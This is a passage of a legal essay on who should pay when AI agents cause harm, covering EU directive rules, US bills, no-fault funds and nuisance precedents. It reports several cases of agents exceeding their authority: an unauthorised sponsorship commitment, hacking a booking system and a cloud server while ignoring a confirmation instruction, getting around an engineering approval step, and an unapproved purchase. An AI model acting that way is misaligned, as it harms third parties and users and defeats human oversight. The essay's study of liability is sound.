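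When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim collect all of it from any of them. A company that pays can seek repayment from the others under national law, with an exception that protects some small firms. If Alder built a small company's software into its assistant and agreed by contract not to seek repayment for defects in that software, Alder must keep to the agreement, but the victim still recovers in full. Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce the award for the victim's own fault. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

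These rules are generous, but only natural persons can claim under the directive, so companies cannot claim for their own losses. The directive also covers only some types of damage.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's stroke | Yes, if a defect caused it | It is a personal injury |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, if a defect caused it | The data had no professional use |
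| The clinic's vaccines | No | The clinic used them only professionally |
| PocketOS's database | No | The company used the data professionally |
| A fee that an agent commits its user to pay | No | No injury or damage to property or data led to the loss |

The clinic and PocketOS could still rely on negligence or contract, because the directive does not affect those claims. But most of the losses in the best-documented agent incidents so far have fallen on businesses, which have no claim under the directive. In England, even the patient might have no equivalent claim. Clyde & Co reports that the UK taskforce thinks the equivalent English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, may cover a smart fridge that contains AI but is unlikely to cover AI software sold by itself.

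The patient's harder problem is to show which product was defective. A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that somebody integrated into, or connected with, its product within its control, which includes connections that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. Alder designed its assistant to hire strangers' agents, so the patient could argue that Alder consented in advance to every connection the assistant made. Alder would then have to pay for a defect in Birch's agent, and perhaps in Cedar's. Alder would reply that nobody can consent to a component they have never heard of, and that an agent hired for one task is a separate service rather than part of its product. The definition of control supports either reading, so a court will have to decide.

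If the court sides with Alder, the patient must find a defect in a particular agent. The directive helps with disclosure of evidence and some presumptions of proof, but it imposes liability only when at least one product was less safe than it should have been. Each of the three companies will say that its agent did exactly what the customer ordered.

### Everyone who supplies one package

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability for new technologies proposed a way around this problem. The proposal covers companies that cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to supply different parts of what the group called a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that would make its supplier liable, but can't show which part, every supplier that might have been responsible would owe the full loss.

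The group suggested deciding whether separate elements form such a unit by looking at whether the companies marketed them together, how much they depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. A burglar alarm sold as part of one company's smart-home system would probably qualify, but an alarm and a doorbell that only share a Wi-Fi network would not.

The proposal is attractive because the suppliers have already dealt with one another. They can decide in their contracts who will keep records, who will insure and how they will divide any loss, and it seems reasonable for them, rather than the victim, to bear the uncertainty about which part failed. The directive has no equivalent rule. Article 12 applies to companies that are each already liable, so it doesn't help a victim who can't show which company is liable.

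The patient would have a good argument for treating Alder and Birch as a unit if Alder had advertised Birch as its booking partner and built the two agents to work together, but Alder's assistant found Birch's agent in a directory that morning. The two agents may use a common protocol, but thousands of other agents use it too, so it is only a slight connection. Birch's agent bought a reminder from Cedar, so there may be a contract between those companies, but a contract for a few cents that no person at either company read is a weak basis for making Cedar liable for Birch's mistakes. The clinic's vendors have even less connection to one another, because X, Y and Z supplied competing products and their agents never cooperated.

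### The developer of the orchestrating agent

Srinivasan suggests a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. The presumption seems designed for this situation. She doesn't develop the idea at length, but the reason for it is easy to see. The orchestrating agent is the only participant with access to the whole task. Its developer can decide which helpers it may use, what information it must give them, and whether it checks their work. The user also knows which agent they gave the task to, but may know nothing about the others. Under the presumption, a court also wouldn't have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product out of other companies' agents.

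In the patient's case the presumption falls on Alder, which seems sensible because Alder could have built its assistant to require every helper to pass on changes of date, or to check with the patient before any instruction about medicine. But Birch's agent also hired a helper, so it orchestrated part of the job, and Birch may know far more than Alder about how its agent uses reminders. A legislature would need a rule for such cases. The simplest is probably to make the developer of the agent that received the human's request pay first, and let that developer claim against developers further down the chain.

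Much would also depend on what counts as a rebuttal. If Alder can avoid liability by showing that its own agent behaved properly, the patient must again look for fault in Birch and Cedar, though Alder must do some of the tracing. If Alder can avoid liability only by identifying another company that is liable and able to pay, the presumption works almost like strict liability. Srinivasan leaves this choice to legislators, and it matters more than the choice of the orchestrator to pay first.

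The presumption fails when there is no orchestrator or there are too many. Agents that trade with one another in an open market may have nobody in charge of the overall task. The clinic faced forty personal assistants, each carrying out a separate request for a separate patient. Even if each one counts as an orchestrator, the presumption only leads the clinic back to X, Y and Z, and it would still need a rule for dividing the loss among them.

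### The deployer as employer

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts could treat AI agents in much the same way. The doctrine holds the employer liable because it chose to entrust a risky activity to somebody else, it can more easily bear or insure the loss, and the prospect of paying encourages it to select, train and supervise with care. The doctrine also protects victims when the employee has no money to pay them, which is always the case with an AI agent.

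The deployer is the natural counterpart to the employer, because a business that runs an agent gives it work, grants it permissions and profits from what it does. PocketOS, for instance, set the coding agent a task and left a powerful token where the agent could access it. If such an agent deleted a stranger's records, the stranger could claim from the business that deployed it without having to investigate the model.

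Lior would pick whoever is most able to affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance, which isn't always the deployer. She expects this often to be the designer or manufacturer early in a technology's life, with the operator or owner becoming the better choice as use spreads. More recently, she told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share too. Where several parties control an agent together, she would hold them jointly and severally liable. Her test is flexible, but a victim who must first find out who had the most control loses some of the benefit of having a payer named in advance.

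The employer analogy fits the patient poorly. She gave the assistant its work, so treating her as its employer would make her responsible for the system that injured her, which nobody wants. Alder is a better candidate because it keeps far more control over how the assistant behaves, but it isn't obvious that Alder employs Birch's agent. A company that hires an outside firm usually isn't liable for that firm's carelessness, and Birch looks more like an outside firm than like Alder's staff. Joint control doesn't solve this, because Alder, Birch and Cedar each controlled a different agent. Srinivasan makes a related point about chains that cross company boundaries. The doctrine applies only if a principal authorised the agent's actions, and here authorisation doesn't carry over from one company to the next.

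### Whoever controlled the harmful step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look at the particular step that did the harm and ask whether the human had authorised it as part of a plan, rather than deciding who pays by role. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains cooperation partly through the way people's plans fit together. Yao claims only that users tend to rely on an AI system as if it shared plans the way a colleague does, and that the law can look for the point where the agent departed from the user's plan.

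Yao's main example is an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

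Yao gives courts four questions to answer from the agent's interaction log, its timestamped record of instructions and actions.

| Question | The Davos sponsorship |
|---|---|
| Did a human set an overall objective? | Yes, access to the forum |
| Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end? | Probably yes, because sponsors get access |
| Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? | It went beyond his instructions, though the answer also depends on what authority to spend or sign he had granted |
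| Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, it was a large financial commitment and he was asleep |

Given the first two answers, the sponsorship counts as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. Someone who specifies a result and leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for those methods, so Heyneman shouldn't automatically be liable for the sponsorship. A human contractor would have to pay instead, but software can't, so Yao moves the responsibility to the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or an approval step. A court could assign some of the fault to Heyneman if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

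The answer would change if the agent had dropped the Davos objective and pursued an aim of its own. The traditional comparison is with an employee who abandons a delivery for a private errand, which lawyers call a frolic. The employer generally stops being liable at that point. Yao would release the user in the same way and make the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Lior rejects the comparison because an agent exists only to perform the functions people gave it and so has no private errands. Her description fits a driverless car better than the test agents that broke into Hugging Face, but she is surely right that an agent's misbehaviour shouldn't leave the victim with nobody to sue. Yao's approach also gives the victim someone to sue, so the practical difference is whether the business that deployed the agent stays liable alongside the developer.

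The Davos case is less helpful for injured outsiders than it first appears, since Heyneman was the user. He lost money because other people treated his agent's promise as his own. Whether he owed the 24,000 francs is a question of contract law, and the answer might make any tort claim unnecessary.

Yao's questions also apply only if there is a harmful step to examine. The patient wanted help with an operation, the booking and the reminder both served that aim, and each agent kept within its permissions. Cedar's message about medicine perhaps called for confirmation, but it was correct when Birch's agent ordered it. The harm occurred because no agent passed on the new date. In the clinic case, all forty agents did what their users wanted, and no single log would show a departure from the plan. Yao accepts that chains of delegation will complicate the evidence. But here even a perfect set of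 logs might not show who should pay, because no agent departed from what its user had authorised.

Yao's approach also gives companies less certainty beforehand, because the court can name a payer only after studying the log. Yao replies that a developer controls the logging and should bear the consequences if records are missing, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where the evidence really is unavailable.

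### The developer, in American proposals

American bills mostly focus on developers, particularly companies that build the most advanced models. None of the proposals from autumn 2026 described here had become law by early December. They differ on whether a developer that took reasonable care should still have to pay.

The SAFE AI Act has attracted the most attention. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November. Beyer said in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of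 the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

Representative Lori Trahan released her own draft, the CLAIM Act, in October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a narrower rule that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would likewise give AI companies a duty of care, and would override state AI laws.

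That override could matter a lot because some of the most ambitious proposals are for state laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July. One would make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers, toolmakers and users from this new liability. It would also cancel contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The institute wants the cost of such harm to fall on the parties whose activity creates the risk. Its other bill, which is closer to the European directive, would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. But courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares that depend on what each contributed to the harm.

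Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under an older bill, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer might have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then claim repayment of the developer's share. This protects the victim when the developer can't be made to pay, but the deployer's right to repayment is then worth little.

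All these proposals work best when one model does something plainly wrong. Axios describes a user in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The SAFE draft's rule would easily cover the person who lost the place, a third party harmed by an action that presumably nobody intended.

This view is hard to apply to the patient's case. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all rented the same model, its developer would be an obvious company to sue, but the model did nothing unintended in any of the three products. If they rented different models, the patient would again have to decide which one to blame. The clinic has the same difficulty, because its forty visitors were meant to send requests and did so within the published limit. The bill on catastrophic harm would not cover the loss of $120,000 of vaccines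 under any sensible definition of catastrophe.

### What the chosen party could object to

Whoever has to pay first will object that their liability has no upper limit. A model developer may supply thousands of businesses whose agents deal with millions of strangers, and it can't see most of what they do. The objection is strongest for companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict model bill, such a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any downstream use or derivative model for five years after release. It can't charge most of those users, inspect their systems or withdraw the model, although the case for naming a payer assumed that the payer could.

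By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for what the bill calls critical harms if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents.

Supporters of a named payer can answer that they have set limits too. The institute's strict bill covers only catastrophic harm. The European directive restricts the types of damage and generally ends claims ten years after the product reached the market, or twenty-five if an injury took a long time to appear. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. But this knowledge includes anything learned while the manufacturer still controlled the product, which it does as long as it can send updates.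 If reports of missed date changes had been arriving for months, Alder couldn't base this defence on what people knew when it launched its assistant.

Another worry is that users and deployers will become careless once somebody else has to pay. PocketOS already had good reason to keep a recent backup outside Railway, but it didn't. A promise that the model developer would cover the loss could only have made a backup seem less urgent. Most of the proposals still give users and deployers some reason to be careful. Courts applying the directive can reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault, and the institute's strict bill leaves ordinary negligence claims available, so a victim could still sue a careless deployer. The developer can also set conditions for using its model, such as requiring approval before any deletion.

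It is less clear that the developer should be barred from recovering anything by contract. The institute worries that a powerful company would force small customers to take over its liability. This concern is realistic, since IMDA's group also worried about users paying for everything. But a complete ban on forced indemnities could also stop a developer from recovering the cost of a reckless deployment from the business that chose it. A narrower rule could void indemnities for the developer's own defects and allow them for uses that the developer had expressly prohibited.

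Strict liability can still reward care, although careful and careless firms must both pay whenever their agents cause harm. The usual argument is that careful firms cause less harm and so pay less. If a careless vendor's agents cause ten losses a year of $120,000 each and a careful vendor's agents cause two, the careless vendor pays $1.2 million and the careful one $240,000. The careless vendor would therefore save money by spending $500,000 on a precaution that prevents eight losses, even if no court ever asks whether it was careful. Under the European directive, strict liability differs less from fault-based liability, because deciding how safe an agent ought to be is often close to deciding how a careful developer would have built it.

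This reply works only if the payer's own precautions reduce the number of accidents, and that was not true of every vendor at the clinic. X could have kept the server running by cutting its agents' requests from 720 to 520, and Y could have done so by cutting its own from 360 to 160. If Z's agents had sent no requests, the server would still have received 1,080 and failed. A rule that made Z pay first would compensate the clinic, but Z could avoid paying only by not working for the clinic, and the vaccines would still have been lost.

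## The view that careful parties owe nothing

Vendor Z could not have saved the vaccines, so many lawyers would conclude that it owes the clinic nothing. On this view, the law should make one person pay for another's loss only if the payer failed to take reasonable care.

People who accept this disagree about whether the victim should be compensated. Some would leave the victim with the loss, as negligence law does unless the victim can prove fault. Others want an insurer or a common fund to compensate the victim, rather than a company that did nothing wrong. Both groups make the same arguments against liability, but only the first would leave the clinic to bear the $120,000.

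### The case for requiring fault

Huberman's *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2020) treats tort law as a practice of corrective justice, in which a person who commits a wrong owes repair to the person who suffered it. Using an autonomous machine is a wrong only if it creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. If Z's agents created no such risk, then Z and the clinic both acted lawfully. A judgment against Z would only move the loss from one innocent party to another and add the cost of a lawsuit.

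Supporters of strict liability can reply that the two are in different positions, because Z chose to sell agents and earns money from them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability, but accepts that the law and ordinary moral thought are both "deeply torn" over when justice requires fault. He therefore argues mostly from how each rule would affect useful activity.

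He mainly argues that companies collect only part of the benefit their systems produce. Suppose a reminder service earns $100,000 a year after running costs, while patients and hospitals gain another $400,000 that it can't charge for. Even with every reasonable precaution, its reminders cause $150,000 of harm a year. If the company must pay for all of that harm, it loses $50,000 a year and closes, and the public loses a service whose benefits exceeded its harms by $350,000 a year. If it must pay only for harm caused by carelessness, it stays open. But the people it injures then bear the $150,000 of harm so that others can have the service, and the argument doesn't justify making them bear it.

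Some supporters of strict liability, including Gabriel Weil, would make the company pay for the harm and would use public subsidies to reward it for the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses has a reason to make its model refuse such questions far too often. A general grant for AI development wouldn't change that, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

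Companies also find it hard to plan for liability that depends on strangers. Z's 120 requests were harmless on any morning when few other agents visited, and Z could not know how many X and Y would send. American courts have worried about this in cases about component makers. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), as Ramakrishnan recounts, California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable for the product somebody else had built around it. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" in everything that people might use with their parts. The comparison fits Z well, but it is weaker for a company like Alder, whose assistant exists partly to hire strangers' agents. Insurers do cover drivers against risks that depend on strangers, but they have decades of data on car crashes.

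Strict liability may also give a company that can't pay for the harm it might cause worse incentives than negligence would. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and so keep its assets. The same reasoning applies to a vendor with $50,000 that could cause a loss of $120,000 or $600,000.

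It is harder to say how much useful activity liability would prevent. Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt", but that is a prediction. Ramakrishnan's best real example is vaccines, because liability probably drove some of them off the market. He quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits a law shielding manufacturers with reviving the market and vaccine research. But the same law also created a fund for people injured by vaccines, so the example supports replacing lawsuits with another form of compensation much better than it supports leaving victims uncompensated.

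### Alice and the midnight class

IMDA's working group tested the fault rule on a hypothetical case in which carelessness is hard to find. Alice uses a personal assistant that operates a web browser by clicking and typing. The provider allows everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbids illegal ones. It also warns that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for its actions. Alice keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, and gives the agent a secure link to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly instructed otherwise.

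Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight the cloud service is down for maintenance, which its service agreement allows, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into the servers, even though the provider has industry-standard security. The attack prolongs the outage, costs the provider money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that hacking was a high-impact action and that it would normally consult Alice. But it expected her to be asleep and thought the class might soon be full.

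The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and to refuse illegal acts. It could also have told the agent provider about known weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. The group disagreed about how much of this the law should require. Some members would limit a developer's responsibility to general risks such as bias and data leaks, because a developer can't anticipate every use of its model. Others thought developers had the most control and should build in strong protections and give more information to the companies further down the chain.

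Another company supplied the software that carried out the agent's clicks. The software worked correctly, so the group could fault the company only if it should have blocked what the agent was doing. That might depend on how the hack worked. For instance, if the agent had used a website already known to be harmful, the company could have put that site on a blocklist.

The group thought the agent provider could reasonably have tested whether the agent obeyed users and whether it tended to act illegally, then added safeguards if the results were poor. It could also have given Alice better ways to supervise the agent. The hypothetical mentions no such tests, only the terms of use and the warning. A claimant would therefore want to know what the agent did in testing when something blocked its access to data. The warning is a weak substitute, because members found it hard to say which risks a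 provider of such a general agent should warn about, other than that agents can be unpredictable. The cloud provider and its other customers also had no reason to read it.

Alice did about as much as anyone could expect. The group proposed to judge her as a "reasonable non-technical user", though a court could expect more of an expert. She could have watched the agent all night, but an assistant that needs constant watching isn't much use, and the burden would grow with every task she gave it. Better instructions might not have helped either, since the agent's reasoning suggests it knew about her instruction and disregarded it.

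The cloud provider was mainly a victim, but it also controlled the security of its customers' documents, while the customers controlled only where they stored them. If the provider's precautions had fallen below the industry standard, it might have recovered less for its own loss and owed something to the customers whose data leaked.

The group accepted that the hack could have happened even with everyone taking reasonable care. It discussed a similar real incident, in which an agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change before it went live. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step.

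In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the danger to outsiders. One answer is that reasonable care includes deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Some members pointed out that a company chooses whether to let its agent navigate the web. If the provider knew that its agent might hack past an obstacle while the user slept, and knew no way to prevent this, a court might find that the provider was careless to release it with such broad access, in which case the premise that everybody was careful would be false.

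Ramakrishnan would also make it easier for the cloud provider to win. American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a claim over lost income or stolen money could fail before anyone examined the provider's precautions. He would extend the developer's duty to cases in which an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned. Hacking a server to book a class seems to meet both conditions. These changes would do little for the clinic, because no agent that visited it did anything resembling a crime or a malfunction.

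The group didn't agree on who should pay if no one was at fault in Alice's case. Supporters of strict liability thought it would spare victims a technical dispute that they were poorly equipped to win. Opponents feared that companies would stay out of some markets if their liability had no clear limit. Some members argued that care shouldn't excuse a company that had released its agent knowing that agents were unpredictable, even if it had developed the agent responsibly. Possible compromises were to apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, to cap the amount, or to limit how many steps away from the agent a victim could be and still claim. Under a one-step limit, the cloud provider could probably claim, but its customers might be too far away, even though they had the least opportunity to protect themselves.

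### Paying victims without finding fault

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ways of dealing with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity in exchange for safety measures, and the net is compensation without fault. Compulsory insurance can support either the stick or the net, depending on what the policy covers.

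| Scheme | Who funds it | What the victim must prove | What happens to the incentive to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insured companies, through premiums | The same as without insurance, which usually includes fault | It survives if premiums reflect each company's safety record |
| No-fault fund | Usually the industry | A loss of a type that the fund covers, and its cause | It weakens unless careless companies pay more |
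| Immunity for safety measures | Nobody compensates the victim, though developers pay for audits or disclosure | That the immunity doesn't apply, or that someone else is liable | Developers have a reason to meet the conditions but less reason to go further |

Compulsory liability insurance would have solved the clinic's problem with Y's insolvency, because an insurer would have paid Y's $36,000 share. It would also improve the incentives of a vendor with only $50,000. The vendor may not care whether it causes a loss of $120,000 or $600,000, but an insurer that has to pay the difference will care, and it can charge more for the riskier agent or refuse to cover it.

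This insurance doesn't help Alice's cloud provider if nobody was at fault, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. No-fault car insurance, which Haykel counts in twelve US states, avoids this problem for many road accidents because the injured person's own insurer pays without first working out who drove badly. People with severe injuries can still sue. A similar policy could pay the clinic for damage that visiting agents caused, but the clinic would have to buy it, so potential victims would fund their own compensation. That may suit a business that already insures its stock, but it is a poor solution for someone whose only involvement was having a document on an affected server.

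A no-fault fund can instead collect from the companies whose products create the risk. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the vaccine industry funds. According to Haykel, it has provided over $4 billion since the 1980s, or roughly $100 million a year. Claimants don't have to show that a manufacturer was careless, but the programme still has to decide whether a vaccine caused the injury. Huberman notes that a Quebec statute also compensates people for vaccine injuries "regardless of responsibility".

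Such a fund would make the clinic's claim much simpler. The clinic would need to show that AI agents had overloaded its server and that the fund covered damage to stock. It wouldn't have to show which vendor's requests did the damage or that any vendor had been careless. It might even recover for a loss that its own badly chosen limit had made likely, unless the rules reduced awards for careless victims.

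AI agents are much harder to cover than vaccines because they do so many different things. Haykel points out that fund managers lack the data to set contributions or standard awards, and could easily collect far too little or far too much. A voluntary fund might also lose its safest members. Suppose five vendors each cause $100,000 of harm a year and five others each cause $500,000. If all ten contributed equally, each would pay $300,000 a year, so the safer five would save money by leaving and paying for their own accidents. The remaining five would then have to pay $500,000 each. A compulsory fund keeps everyone in, but it makes careful vendors subsidise careless ones unless it charges by safety record.

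Haykel would therefore start with pilot schemes for narrow, well-defined losses. One might cover unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. A federal programme for reporting incidents could supply the missing data. He also suggests combining funds with liability, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does. It compensates victims when the responsible party can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from that party. Companies would still have a reason to take care, and victims wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to end.

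Granting developers immunity in return for safety measures is meant to prevent accidents rather than compensate for them. Haykel discusses two proposals as they stood in 2025. California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to audit and certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers from liability for errors their systems made when used by licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. In return, developers would have had to publish detailed information about their products' limits and risks, and they would have lost this protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently. The professionals would have remained responsible for their own advice.

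Companies have the strongest incentive to take care just before the audit. Haykel worries that private auditors would compete for customers by being lenient, and that new capabilities could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months. Even a competent company may certify something unsafe. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase before releasing it. The sum was trivial, but the failure suggests that passing a safety check is a weak reason to take away a stranger's right to sue.

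Narrower shields would let victims recover more. A state could cap what a certified developer owes, or protect it only from claims by its own customers. Haykel notes that the second option would respect the bargain customers had accepted while preserving the rights of bystanders, who made no such bargain. The clinic and Alice's cloud provider could then still sue.

### The duty to repair

Corrective justice, which provides the moral case for fault, also provides an objection to these alternatives. If X carelessly sent hundreds of requests at once, X should repair the harm it did to the clinic. Under a no-fault fund, X might pay only as much as a vendor whose agents had never hurt anyone. The clinic would be compensated, but nobody would have established that X wronged it, and X would owe nothing to the clinic itself.

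The usual reply is that the objection applies only if someone did wrong. If everyone took reasonable care, there is no wrong to correct, and a fund doesn't let anybody escape a duty. The remaining question is how to share the losses from a useful activity. Huberman discusses a theory of enterprise liability that treats this as a matter of distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Under this theory, it is fair for companies and users who gain from AI agents to contribute to the losses, even if they did nothing wrong. This also answers the complaint about the reminder service, because the $150,000 in accident losses would no longer fall only on the people it injured.

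The reply doesn't work for a fund that also covers careless accidents, as nearly any practical fund would, since it pays before anyone has investigated fault. Huberman's later article, *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, starts from the same worry that people may be unable to trace harm from unpredictable machines to any human wrong, and turns to vicarious liability, the kind that employers bear for their employees. A more modest solution is to keep a right of recovery, as the oil spill fund does. The fund would pay the clinic at once and then sue any careless vendor. It would still have to prove that a vendor could be careless while all its agents stayed within the clinic's published limit.

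## Whether a step that is harmless alone can be wrongful

Vendors X, Y and Z can each argue that thirty requests from one agent do no harm. Judges began rejecting defences of this kind in the nineteenth century, in disputes over blocked paths, noise and polluted rivers. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), several people acting independently had obstructed a right of way. The claimant could not show how much each had contributed, but Lord Justice James thought he didn't have to. He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left on a path may bother nobody, but a hundred can make the path useless, and no owner can escape liability by saying that his own barrow did no damage.

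In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival refreshment businesses each played an organ near the claimant's house. One owner argued that two rights cannot make a wrong. Mr Justice Chitty held that they can if the combined noise is a nuisance and the two act with "each being aware of what the other is doing". He ordered each man to stop his own share of the noise.

Most of the other cases are about rivers, and the Supreme Court of New Zealand reviewed several of them in *Michael John Smith v Fonterra Co-operative Group Ltd* (2024), a case about climate change. A dye works on the River Hebble argued in 1867 that other factories had already fouled the water. The Lord Chancellor replied that this excuse would let the dye works go on polluting even if the claimant stopped everyone else. Twenty years later, in *Blair v Deakin*, another dye works said that its waste was harmless by the time it reached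 the factories downstream. Mr Justice Kay pointed out that if the claimants had to prove that one polluter's waste was harmful by itself, the polluters "might all laugh" at them.

North American courts agreed. In *Woodyear v Schaefer* (1881), Maryland's highest court ordered a slaughterhouse to stop dumping blood in a river, although many other slaughterhouses did the same. In *Warren v Parkhurst* (1904), a New York court let a landowner bring a single suit to stop twenty-six polluters of one creek, each of whom had separately done only nominal harm.

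The American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law American judges often follow, later explained why a small contribution can be wrongful. Slightly polluting a stream may be reasonable when the stream is clean, but unreasonable when the polluter knows that other people's waste has already brought it close to serious harm. Whether conduct is wrongful therefore depends partly on what others are known to be doing. On this principle, an agent that sends thirty requests to an idle server acts differently from one that sends the same thirty requests to a server about to fail.

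### From stopping a nuisance to paying for an accident

The clinic cannot simply apply this rule, because the old claimants mostly wanted an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something in the future. By the time Mr Justice Chitty gave his order, both organ owners knew about each other because they were defendants in the same case. The clinic could probably meet the same requirement tomorrow by writing to all three vendors. But it wants money for what happened on one past morning, and before then none of the vendors may have known about the others' agents.

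An injunction is also a milder remedy than damages. The organ owner had to give up only his own noise, while Z might have to pay for vaccines that 1,080 other requests would have spoiled anyway. The Texas court in *Landers* let a landowner seek full damages from independent polluters, but he claimed that their pipelines had broken. Each had allegedly done something wrong before the salt water mixed, so the court didn't have to decide whether two leaks that were harmless alone could be wrongful together.

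Courts also apply different tests in nuisance and negligence. Private nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land, so a court looks mainly at how badly the defendant's activity interferes with it. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have acted differently from the defendant. The two tests often overlap in practice, because a reasonable person considers how others are likely to behave. Suppose a sign on a bridge limits each lorry to ten tonnes. The driver of a nine-tonne lorry is normally entitled to cross. But if she can see that the bridge is already full of lorries and starting to sag, she is careless to drive on, and complying with the weight limit does little to excuse her.

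The driver is careless because she can see the bridge. The main limit on extending the old cases to negligence is therefore that the vendor must have known of the danger or should have found out about it. The extension needs evidence of this for the particular vendor, but no new doctrine.

One American court has applied similar reasoning to automated visitors. In 2000, eBay asked a federal court in California to stop Bidder's Edge, a company whose software searched eBay's auctions about 100,000 times a day. Those searches made up at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received and had not crashed anything, but the court granted an injunction, partly because other companies would probably copy Bidder's Edge if the court denied one, and their combined searches could shut out eBay's customers. eBay's claim was for trespass to its computers, and California's highest court later held in *Intel v Hamidi*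 (2003) that such a claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system. The clinic's server did fail, but the clinic had published a limit that visitors could reasonably read as an invitation, whereas eBay had told Bidder's Edge to stay away.

### The climate cases

Climate change is the largest example of harm from many separately permitted acts, and climate cases have forced modern courts to decide how far the old rule extends.

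Mike Smith, a Māori elder and climate campaigner, sued seven New Zealand companies that emit greenhouse gases or supply fuels that release them. He alleged that they were helping to damage his family's coastal land and places of cultural importance. He asked for a declaration that they had acted unlawfully and for orders requiring them to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The companies filed evidence that they complied with every relevant regulation, and Smith did not dispute it. They also argued that at least 99.8% of the world's emissions came from other sources.

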